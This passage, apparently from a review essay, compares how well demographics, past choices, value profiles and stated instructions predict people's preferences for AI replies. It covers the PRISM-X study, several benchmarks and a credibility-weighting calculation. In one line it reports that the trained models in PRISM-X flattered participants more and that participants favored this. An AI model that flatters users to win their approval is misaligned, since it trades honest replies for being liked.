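When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, however, even the best language models often explained almost none. Most of the text-rating datasets in Hu and Collier's comparison fall in this range. Raters' characteristics explained very little of the variance in politeness ratings for emails, so even perfect use of the profile would hardly have improved predictions. For irony, raters' characteristics explained 9.1%, but adding profiles to the prompt raised the variance explained by only about one percentage point on average, so a better language model could gain more there.

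The regression ignores interactions, so a trained language model is a useful second check if the researchers test it on new people. *Beyond Demographics* did this for politeness and offensiveness, and found that a profile of age, gender, race and education added almost nothing. For those tasks, a more capable model might be less likely to predict differences between men and women that don't exist, but it would probably not be much better at predicting what a particular woman will find offensive.

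## Demographics compared with a person's own past choices

If people differ in lasting ways that demographic attributes miss, the replies a user has liked and disliked should predict that user's next choice much better than the attributes do.

### Turning past ratings into a written profile

Sorensen and colleagues compared demographics with past choices by measuring how much each lowered a model's average loss. They divided each rater's ratings at random into two sets. One language model, the encoder, read the first set and wrote a value profile, which might include a line such as "Strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy." A second model, the decoder, received this profile and a text from the second set, and predicted how the person had rated that text. The researchers trained only the decoder, because training the encoder too might have led it to write profiles that helped the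 decoder but made no sense to people.

Other decoders received either no information about the rater, a demographic profile, or the first set of ratings itself. The encoder wrote each value profile from those ratings, so comparing predictions made from the ratings with predictions made from the value profiles shows how much useful information the value profiles lose.

Past ratings were the best predictor in all four large datasets. Value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographic profiles helped little, except in OpinionQA, where they were more informative than value profiles. Combining demographics with value profiles usually worked better than using either alone, so demographics sometimes added information that the value profiles lacked.

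Only three of the four datasets provide evidence about differences between people. They cover political opinions, hateful comments, and the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), and none involves choosing between two replies. In the fourth, the "raters" are values, rights and duties, which the researchers treated as if each had its own opinions.

The PRISM data were too small for firm conclusions. Sorensen and colleagues used about 8,000 choices by 1,400 people, fewer than six per person, so the encoder usually had to infer someone's values from two to four choices. In DICES, each rater had supplied about 400 ratings. Past choices seemed to help in PRISM too, but the results were noisy.

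### Grouping people by how they rate

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether a few shared profiles could replace individual ones, since a developer may not want to keep a separate profile for every user. They drew 100 value profiles at random and calculated how well each one predicted each rater's first set of ratings. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions overall when each rater was matched with the most suitable one. New raters joined the group whose profile best fitted their own first set of ratings.

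These profile groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping. In DICES, two profile groups outperformed grouping by country. Four outperformed grouping by how important religion was to the rater for hateful comments, and grouping by political ideology for OpinionQA. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information about raters in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA.

In OpinionQA, the groups largely followed political ideology, although the encoder had seen only people's answers. One group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. In DICES, the groups differed little on any demographic attribute. One group's profile described a "high tolerance for offensive language", and the other's mentioned "sensitivity to potential harm". The main division in DICES was therefore between lenient and strict raters, and strictness does not help predict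 which of two replies a person will choose.

However, a developer can't place a new user in a profile group until that person has rated something.

### Predicting a person's values

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with many more people. The researchers turned 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days." A model received either a person's demographic details or up to 200 of their statements, and had to pick the statements that person would agree with on other questions. The table shows results for 800 people when the researchers merged similar answers, which often left only two options.

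| Method | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | None | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50 value statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 200 value statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | None | 65.0% |
| Small Llama model trained on the survey | Demographics | 67.4% |
| Small Llama model trained on the survey | 200 value statements | 73.5% |
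| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 200 value statements | 73.7% |

For GPT-4o, demographics were about as useful as 50 statements of the person's own values. But with 200 statements, GPT-4o did worse than a method that ignored the person and always gave the most common answer. Much of the apparent benefit of both kinds of information may therefore have come from telling GPT-4o what people generally say.

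The trained models give a better comparison because they had already learned the common answers. Demographics raised accuracy 2.4 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer, and value statements raised it 8.5 points. The last row shows that this gain does not depend on a language model, since Jiang and colleagues got the same accuracy by finding the respondents whose answers were most similar to a person's and predicting the majority answer among them.

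By this measure, a person's other answers were therefore over three times as informative as their demographics. But even with 200 answers, the best methods were wrong about a quarter of the time, and few users will tell a chatbot that much about their values.

### Predicting choices between replies

A choice between two replies is harder to learn from than a statement of values because it does not come with a reason. Someone who prefers the shorter of two replies about immigration may like short replies or may agree with that reply's view. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to infer the reasons. A language model guesses which reply a user preferred in each past comparison and explains why, and the method discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It then keeps the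 set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices and turns it into a short description of the user, called a persona. Finally, it selects the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs of replies on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later used the same benchmark. The table shows how often different methods picked the reply that a PRISM participant had preferred. In the first four rows, an untrained Llama model acts as the judge.

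| Method | Ryan, 8B model | Ryan, 70B model | P-GenRM, 8B model | P-GenRM, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 52.8% | 54.4% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Judge with demographics | 54.1% | 53.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Judge with the user's past choices | 54.9% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Judge with a SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 53.3% | 57.0% | 54.7% | 58.2% |
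| Reward model trained on everyone's choices | 64.3% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| The same reward model with personas | 63.1% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM | – | – | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Demographics changed the judges' accuracy by about one point at most, while past choices raised it by two to four points. However, the advantage of past choices depended on the size of the judge. The smallest model that Ryan and colleagues tested, which has 3 billion parameters, was 55.0% accurate with demographics and 51.7% accurate with past choices. A weak model may not be able to work out what a handful of choices have in common.

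The largest gain in the table came from learning what PRISM participants generally like. The shared reward model learned this from thousands of comparisons, and it beat every untrained judge by at least five percentage points without any information about who was choosing. Adding personas to it made no clear difference.

The benchmark probably exaggerates this gap. It uses only pairs on which AI judges disagreed, so they were bound to be difficult for an untrained AI judge. The filter was meant to select questions of taste, but it may also have selected pairs whose replies were almost equally good.

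P-GenRM is the only method in the table that uses personal information and clearly beats the shared reward model. It infers from a user's past choices what that user would care about in the current conversation, writes a list of weighted criteria, and scores each reply against them. Its lead of two to three points may come partly from the personal information, but unlike the shared model, P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it gives a score and had extra training on difficult pairs. Comparing it with a version trained in the same way without any user's history would show how much of the lead comes from the personal information.

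Another test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the user's own history matters and that people with similar preferences are a poor substitute. Their system can also score a reply as if for these similar users. When the 8B model used only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. When it averaged 16 scores based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users, accuracy rose to 68.1%, but with 16 similar users it dropped to 64.6%.

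Developers could also ask people what they want. Before chatting, PRISM participants had described how an AI model should behave, such as being kind and truthful. On a sample of the PRISM data, OpenAI's o3 model predicted participants' preferences correctly 62.4% of the time with no information about them, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with these descriptions. Combining the descriptions with an inferred persona and the participant's scores for qualities such as factuality and creativity raised accuracy to 66.2%. The sample covered only 15% of the data, so the differences of about one point could be due to chance.

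### Testing personalized models on the people they were made for

Predicting old choices tests personalization only indirectly. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later to try models adapted to them. The 530 people who returned, from 52 countries, each chatted with four unnamed models side by side on four kinds of topic. They typed an opening message, then picked the best of the four replies.

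| Model | What it used | How often people picked its first reply | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually trained | Everyone's PRISM choices, plus a code learned from the user's own | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on pooled choices | Everyone's PRISM choices | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Generic Llama model | No PRISM data | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Prompted Llama model | A description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

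The prompted model came last, behind a generic model that had no information about the user. Each participant randomly received one of two versions of the prompted model. In one, the description of the participant contained only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment status. In the other, it also included a GPT-4o summary of their past conversations, choices and stated preferences.

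After a longer conversation, participants rated the individually trained model 65 out of 100 on average, about six points higher than the generic model, which was told nothing about them. Models given summaries averaged 59, about the same as the generic model, and models given only demographics averaged 52, about seven points below it.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences between the prompting conditions as "minimal" and mostly analyze the conditions together. The seven-point gap seems more than minimal, since it exceeds the best model's lead over the generic one. But different people rated the two kinds of prompt, and some of the gap may be due to one group rating more generously. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that summaries work better than demographics.

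Participants may also have disliked the prompted model because its replies were shorter, and not because they matched their preferences poorly. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would pick it. The prompted model's first replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which on its own would multiply the odds by about 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

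Length also explains part of the success of the two trained models. Their extra 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25, while the observed multipliers were 1.31 for the model trained on pooled choices and 1.46 for the individually trained one. The individually trained model kept a significant lead over the generic model after adjusting for length. The trained models also flattered participants more and acted more like a friend, and participants favored both traits. Developers may have good reasons not to satisfy these shared tastes.

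Individual training added little to pooled training. Participants rated the individually trained model 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the difference in their final rankings was not statistically significant. This tests individual taste more directly than the benchmark results do, because the two models had the same starting point, learned from the same data, and differed only in whether the training used the participant's identity.

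The test could still have missed strong tastes. Most people had supplied only a couple of dozen comparisons in PRISM, on topics of their own choosing, and their tastes might have changed in two years. A change in tastes is the less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still applied. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people with similar tastes may ask similar questions, so a model trained on pooled choices could learn to answer each kind of question the way its typical askers prefer.

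Participants also guessed which model had been adapted to them, and 79% of the time they picked the model they liked best. They found the model trained on pooled choices more personal than the prompted model, although only the prompted model had a description of the user. Users may think a reply is tailored to them just because it is good, so their impressions are weak evidence that personalization works.

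### Simulated versions of the same people

Researchers often test personalization on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, stated preferences for AI and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and was asked to rank the models as that person would.

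Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The simulated rankings had an average tau of 0.22 with the real ones, while participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations had a tau of 0.57. This means that GPT-4o put about 61% of the pairs of models in the same order as the participant, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on about 78%.

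GPT-4o named the participant's favorite model 40.1% of the time. Always naming the most popular model would have been right about a third of the time, so the profile and the conversations together added perhaps seven points. Some of that gain may have come from the conversations alone, since people who dislike a reply often say so in their next message. When GPT-4o had to hold the conversations itself, it named the right favorite 32.3% of the time, and tau fell to 0.11.

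The 0.57 figure probably overstates how stable people's preferences are, because participants gave the ratings and the rankings in the same session. Their agreement with themselves a month later would presumably be lower, which would make the simulated users look somewhat better by comparison.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the prompted models in the main experiment were small and used unoptimized prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models. These systems gained little from a profile, but the results don't establish how much a better model could learn from one.

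### What fills the gap that demographics leave

When demographics explain only a few percent of the disagreement between people, the rest includes personal taste that a system could learn from a user's behavior, but also noise, passing moods and tastes so specific that nothing else about the person reveals them. If the last three make up much of the rest, we would expect individual training to produce only a small gain, as it did in PRISM-X.

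Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these possibilities for survey answers. They used data from 2,057 Americans who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and calculated how far each answer was from the average answer to that question. They found that 61.2% of the variance in these differences was stable from one occasion to the next and 38.8% was noise, so people did differ in lasting ways.

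Most of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points, was a person-by-item interaction, meaning it was specific to particular questions. Only 6.4 points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. In Ahn and colleagues' example, a person may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Both tastes may last for decades, but knowing one does not help predict the other.

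Individual tastes are hard to predict even from a detailed record. GPT-4.1-mini, given a long profile built from each person's other answers, recovered about 10% of the stable question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. In a related set of studies with people from the same pool, GPT-4.1 explained 2.2% of the variance in how people differed from the average when given their demographics, and 4.4% when given their full records. A simple regression trained on other participants' answers explained 9.0% using the same full records, so GPT-4.1 missed some of the information in them. The regression still left most of the variance unexplained.

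The profile worked much better for policy questions than for others. On ten questions about support for policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of stable question-specific variation. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7. Political opinions tend to go together, so knowing one helps predict others. If preferences over AI replies behave the same way, past choices will help most when a new request resembles an old one, and the choices of a user who always asks for code will do little to predict how that person wants to be comforted.

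*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides stronger evidence for learnable tastes. It analyzes about 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and estimates how much users differ in the importance they give to accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features. A typical user would pick a reply with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer replies without tables.

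They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates and calculated how often each would prefer a reply selected from ten models to the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. Users preferred the selected reply 54% of the time when the selection system used only the prompt and the ten replies, and 65% of the time when a second system also used the user's tastes. Learning those tastes from 40 simulated choices closed 58% of the gap between the two systems in how much users valued the replies.

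These figures suggest much larger benefits than PRISM-X found, but they come from simulated users. Those users had fixed tastes and chose by the same formula that the system used to learn about them, which makes learning easier than it would be in practice. The estimates of how much people differ are also uncertain, because Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person. Someone who wants a table on Monday and plain prose on Tuesday would count as two people with different tastes. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates may include such changes within a person, which were large in the PRISM conversations that Chen and colleagues studied.

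The benefit also shrank when the system had to choose a model before seeing any replies, as a company would to avoid paying for ten replies to every message. When the system had learned their tastes from 40 choices, the simulated users preferred its selection only 53% of the time.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with one ranking method and 0.43 with another. These figures may understate how well the overall ranking fits most people, because one person's votes, spread over many models, give a very noisy ranking, and a noisy ranking correlates weakly with any other. The large disagreement between two standard methods on the same users is also a sign of noise. Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models from each half would help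 distinguish noise from lasting taste. If a user's two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled other people's, the differences between users would reflect lasting taste.

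## When customizing by group or culture works

A developer can give every user the same model, set a default for each group, or adapt replies to each person. A group default is worth having only if it suits people better than the shared model does before the developer can learn much about the individual.

In PRISM-X, the model trained on pooled choices did nearly as well as the individually trained one, even though participants often wanted contradictory things. Kirk and colleagues suggest that most users benefit from preferences they share.

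### What a label is worth for a new user

Suppose a developer wants to know how much more a new user likes warm replies than brisk ones. Suppose also that when users rate this difference, country explains 5% of the variance in their ratings, lasting differences between people in the same country explain 35%, and noise explains 60%. In seven of the ten datasets that Hu and Collier compared, all the recorded characteristics together explained less than 5%.

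The developer wants to estimate a user's average taste, meaning the average of the user's ratings if there were enough of them. Average tastes have a variance of 0.40, of which 0.05 is between countries and 0.35 is within them. If the developer guesses the overall average for everyone, the expected squared error is 0.40. Guessing the average for the user's country reduces the error to 0.35. Using a single rating from the user reduces it to 0.24, even if the developer doesn't know the country.

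To get the most out of a rating, the developer should not take it at face value, because more than half of its variance is noise. The best guess lies between the user's own record and the group's average:

guess = Z × (average of the user's n ratings) + (1 − Z) × (group average)

The user's record is wrong because of noise, which has a variance of 0.60/n after n ratings. The group average is wrong because the user differs from the group, with a variance of 0.35. The expected squared error of the guess is therefore:

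error = Z² × 0.60/n + (1 − Z)² × 0.35

The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to Z is zero, which gives:

Z = n / (n + 0.60/0.35)

A developer who doesn't know the group uses the overall average instead of the group average, and 0.40 instead of 0.35. After one rating, Z is 0.40 and the error is 0.24.

| Ratings by the user | Error without the country | Error with the country | Weight on the user's own ratings when the country is known |
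|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.221 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.162 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 85% |

In this example, knowing the country is worth about a fifth of one rating. After five ratings, it hardly matters.

Insurers use the same formula. They first put a customer in a class based on facts such as age and territory, then adjust the price as the customer's own claims come in, according to the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*. The weight on those claims is n/(n + K), where K is one customer's year-to-year variance divided by the variance between customers in the class. Educational testers treat exam scores similarly. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) gives a 1947 formula by Kelley that pulls a student's score toward the average of all students. The weight on the student's own score is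 the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between students.

### Why learning about a person takes longer in practice

The formula assumes every rating measures the same fixed taste. But someone may want warmth when asking about a breakup and none when asking about a tax form. A rating from the first conversation is then little help in predicting what they want in the second.

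Suppose that only 0.10 of the 0.35 is a general liking for warmth, that the other 0.25 is specific to the kind of request, and that the difference between countries is the same for all requests. The developer wants to predict the user's taste for a kind of request the user has never made, such as a question about taxes, from ratings that each concern a different kind. Without the country, one rating reduces the error only from 0.40 to 0.38. It takes three ratings to match the country label, and even after ten the error is 0.30. The error can never fall below 0.25, because ratings on other subjects can't show the part of the user's taste that is specific to tax questions.

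Real tastes may be even more specific than this. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, a general tendency accounted for only about a tenth of the stable differences between people.

A group default can therefore stay useful for longer than the first calculation implies, especially when a user turns to a new subject. When a user first asks about taxes, for example, the developer may have thousands of ratings of tax replies by people in the user's country and none by the user. Those ratings help only if people in that country want different things from tax replies than people elsewhere do.

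### What happened with travelers and shoppers

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested how well a system can predict a person's choices before it has seen any of them. The choices were about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, not AI replies, but an AI system faces the same problem with a new user. For each of seven datasets, the researchers fitted a statistical model to other people's choices and tested it on 100 new people, with and without facts about them.

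| What people chose between | Some of the facts about each person | Accuracy without the facts | Accuracy with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Age, gender, income | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Train, high-speed maglev or car in Switzerland | Age, gender, income, purpose of trip | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| New cars in the US | Age, income, daily mileage, environmental attitudes | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| New cars in China | The same | 50.5% | 50.1% |
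| Gasoline or electric car | Age, income, budget, access to charging | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Ways to travel in London | Age, gender, driving license, household cars | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Six-packs of beer | Age, income, usual type of beer, usual price | 46.1% | 54.0% |

The facts helped substantially in only two cases, both of which included information much closer to the choice than age or gender. Someone without a driver's license can't choose to drive across London, and a person's usual beer is almost a past choice. In the credit card dataset, the only one limited to age, gender and income, the gain was 0.4 percentage points. Learning what people in general want from a credit card had raised accuracy from 51% to 74%.

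Arcanjo and colleagues also had a language model estimate each new person's preferences without data on anyone's choices. Adding the facts about the person made these estimates more accurate in three datasets and less accurate in four. For credit cards, adding the customer's age, gender and income lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.7%. In three of the seven datasets, a system that started with no information about people's preferences matched the language model's accuracy after observing one choice.

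A developer who can't wait to observe a new user's choices can ask the user questions instead. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by learning which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The system learns these patterns from other users' complete profiles, then picks the questions whose answers reveal the most about the new user. It reached 80.8% agreement with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed far fewer questions. Like a group default, this method uses information from other people, but it matches the user to them by their answers instead of their nationality or age.

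### When a group default beats a shared model

A group default can only help if the groups need different replies. People in different countries do need different replies about local facts such as emergency numbers. For matters of taste, the developer has to check that the most popular reply differs between groups, since two groups can have clearly different preferences and still share a favorite.

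The developer also needs data from enough members of each group. In the example with warm replies, countries' true averages vary around the overall average with a variance of 0.05. If the developer estimates a country's average from single ratings by m people, the estimate has an error variance of 0.95/m. With fewer than 19 people, this is larger than 0.05, and the overall average is the better guide to what people there want. If country explained only 1% of the variance, the developer would need 99 people. Collecting more ratings from each person lowers these numbers, but the developer in the example would still need at least seven people, because a handful of people may be unusual however often they rate.

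These thresholds are a problem for small groups. Oh and colleagues trained reward models for some countries with only a few dozen participants, and the DICES safety data include ten Indigenous raters. Insurers handle small classes by mixing a class's own average with the average of all classes, according to *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*. If a developer did the same with the numbers above, a ten-person group's own average would get a weight of 10/(10 + 19), or 34%.

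Finally, the default should help every group it applies to. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) describes an invented example in which a model is given people's age and sex. Its total errors fall from 50 to 24, but its predictions get worse for young women and don't improve for old men, because the model is too simple to capture how the groups differ. A developer who looked only at the total would not notice that some groups had not benefited.

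When these conditions hold and the user is new, a group default is a reasonable first guess. The developer should then let the user's own choices override it quickly.

### Serving a person and matching a population

Some developers want to predict a whole population's responses rather than each individual's. For example, a health agency that wants to test a message about vaccination may ask a language model how a country's people would respond. The agency needs the right distribution of answers, and it doesn't matter which simulated person gives which answer.

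Matching the spread of preferences can even make a model worse at serving individuals. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A and 30% prefer B. A model that assigns A to a random 70% of people and B to the rest matches the population exactly but is right for only 58% of individuals. A model that assigns A to everyone is right for 70%, even though it doesn't match the spread.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses demographics to reproduce the spread of answers in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. For each question and country, a language model selects age and gender, and adds education, religion and ethnicity where relevant. The method combines these attributes into groups, such as older Catholic women, and drops any that the model rates as implausible. It then writes several points of view for each group, predicts the answers that would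 follow from each point of view, and averages the predictions.

The researchers measured the distance between predicted and real answers on a scale where 0 means identical. Their method reduced this distance by 8.4% to 26.4%, depending on the language model and the set of questions, compared with an earlier method that averages models trained on texts from different communities. The improvement was largest on questions where no answer had a clear majority.

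Much of the benefit came from variety within groups. When Wu and colleagues wrote only one point of view per group, the average distance for one model rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 on the full collection.

The method also worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more. If the predictions describe real groups, the opposite should happen, since a group that makes up 30% of a country should influence the result more than one that makes up 2%. Wu and colleagues found that predictions for larger groups tended to be less accurate, which may explain the result. Some of the improvement may also come simply from making the answers more varied, but demographics did contribute, because the predictions generally got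 worse when the researchers kept the variety and removed the groups.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about when profiles help. They had six language models answer questions from four American and German surveys, with and without a profile giving five facts about each respondent. From each survey, they chose the ten questions on which respondents disagreed most and the ten on which they agreed most. Adding profiles made the models better at reproducing the spread of answers on the questions that divided people, but worse on the questions where people agreed.

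A likely reason is that a language model without a profile gives much the same answer every time. This works when nearly everyone agrees, and adding a profile can then only move the model away from the common answer. When people disagree, the model needs some basis for varying its answers.

However, these results are not mainly about demographics, because the five facts could also be opinions or habits. Only 52 of the 582 items in the largest survey were demographic. The best profiles used the items that correlated most strongly with the question in the survey data, and these could easily be other opinions. The results were worse when the language models chose the facts.

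Neither study tested whether a simulated person gave the same answers as the real one. Wu and colleagues say that their method is not meant to predict an identifiable person's beliefs, and that its results should not replace surveys or consultation with the people concerned.

### Using labels without guessing anyone's taste

The best arguments for recording demographic attributes hold even if the attributes predict an individual's preferences poorly. One is that developers need them to find out which groups a model serves badly. If a minority makes up a tenth of users, and 60% of them are satisfied compared with 82% of everyone else, overall satisfaction is still about 80%, and developers can't see the gap without demographic labels. Gaps are even easier to miss for combinations of attributes, because each combination has few members. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model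 performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a method that can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), which studies decisions such as lending, argues that leaving out group labels generally does not remove a model's unequal effects. It proposes gathering more data about people in the disadvantaged group so that predictions about each of them are more accurate. An AI developer could likewise collect more ratings from people whom the assistant serves badly and add them to the shared training data, without the assistant needing to know a user's age or ethnicity.

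Labels also help developers recruit varied raters and notice when an average hides a minority's judgment. If nine White raters and one Black rater had judged the "lynching tree" conversation, about four of the ten would probably have objected, and a majority vote would have passed a reply that most Black raters called unsafe. A developer who recorded race and recruited enough Black raters could instead review any reply that most members of one group call unsafe, without assuming that a particular Black user would object.

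Shared norms are another reason to customize by group. A religious school may want its assistant to follow the school's rules on how to discuss sexuality, even if its students and teachers privately disagree about them. How well religion predicts each person's preferences doesn't matter here, because the school has chosen a rule for everyone who uses its assistant. This justifies letting a community set its own rules, but not guessing them from a demographic label. It also doesn't settle who speaks for the community, and a student who uses a different assistant at home may want different answers.

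### Stereotypes, privacy and people unlike their group

Using a label to choose replies for an individual is harder to defend. Language models tend to place people closer to their group's average than they really are, and a reply written for a typical member can insult an atypical one. Wu and colleagues warn that their method may reproduce stereotypes and that its step for removing implausible groups could exclude real minorities, such as people whose religion is rare in their ethnic group.

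Even an accurate group average will make predictions worse for many people. In the earlier example with warm replies, if there are two countries of equal size and tastes within each follow a bell curve, using the country's average reduces the expected error from 0.40 to 0.35. But for more than four in ten users, it is a worse guess than the overall average.

Customizing by group also raises privacy concerns. Companies often know a user's country anyway, but religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation are sensitive, and a company that stores them can leak or misuse them. If such a label improves predictions less than a single rating does, it is hard to justify collecting it to choose a tone of voice. Better predictors, such as a user's opinions and habits, can be just as private as their religion. Fröhling and colleagues do argue, however, that looking beyond demographics lowers the risk of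 reducing people to a few crude categories.

Users seem to prefer methods that let them say what they want. At the end of PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked the 530 participants to rate six ways of personalizing an AI model. Participants rated how useful each one would be, how much control it would leave them, and how comfortable they would feel with it, and the researchers averaged these ratings into an acceptability score from 0 to 100.

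| What the model would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | 76 |
| The user's ratings of replies | 73 |
| All of the user's past conversations | 64 |
| Demographics, such as age, gender or education | 61 |
| Psychological traits, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, recorded by a camera | 36 |

The first two methods, which rely on preferences that users state or show explicitly, averaged 74. The other four, which infer preferences from other information, averaged 53, though the camera method lowers that average considerably. Demographics alone scored 15 points below written instructions, and also scored below a method that would read everything the user had ever typed to the assistant.

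The participants may be more comfortable than most people with the use of their demographic information, since they had already given it to the researchers and come back for a second study. The question also mentioned only age, gender and education. People might object more to a model that adapts to their religion or ethnicity.

A developer can make a group default more acceptable by showing it to the user. An assistant could tell a new user in Brazil that, because of their location, it will write in Portuguese and assume Brazilian law applies, and let them change either setting. It could ask users what tone they prefer and whether to mention faith, instead of using a default.
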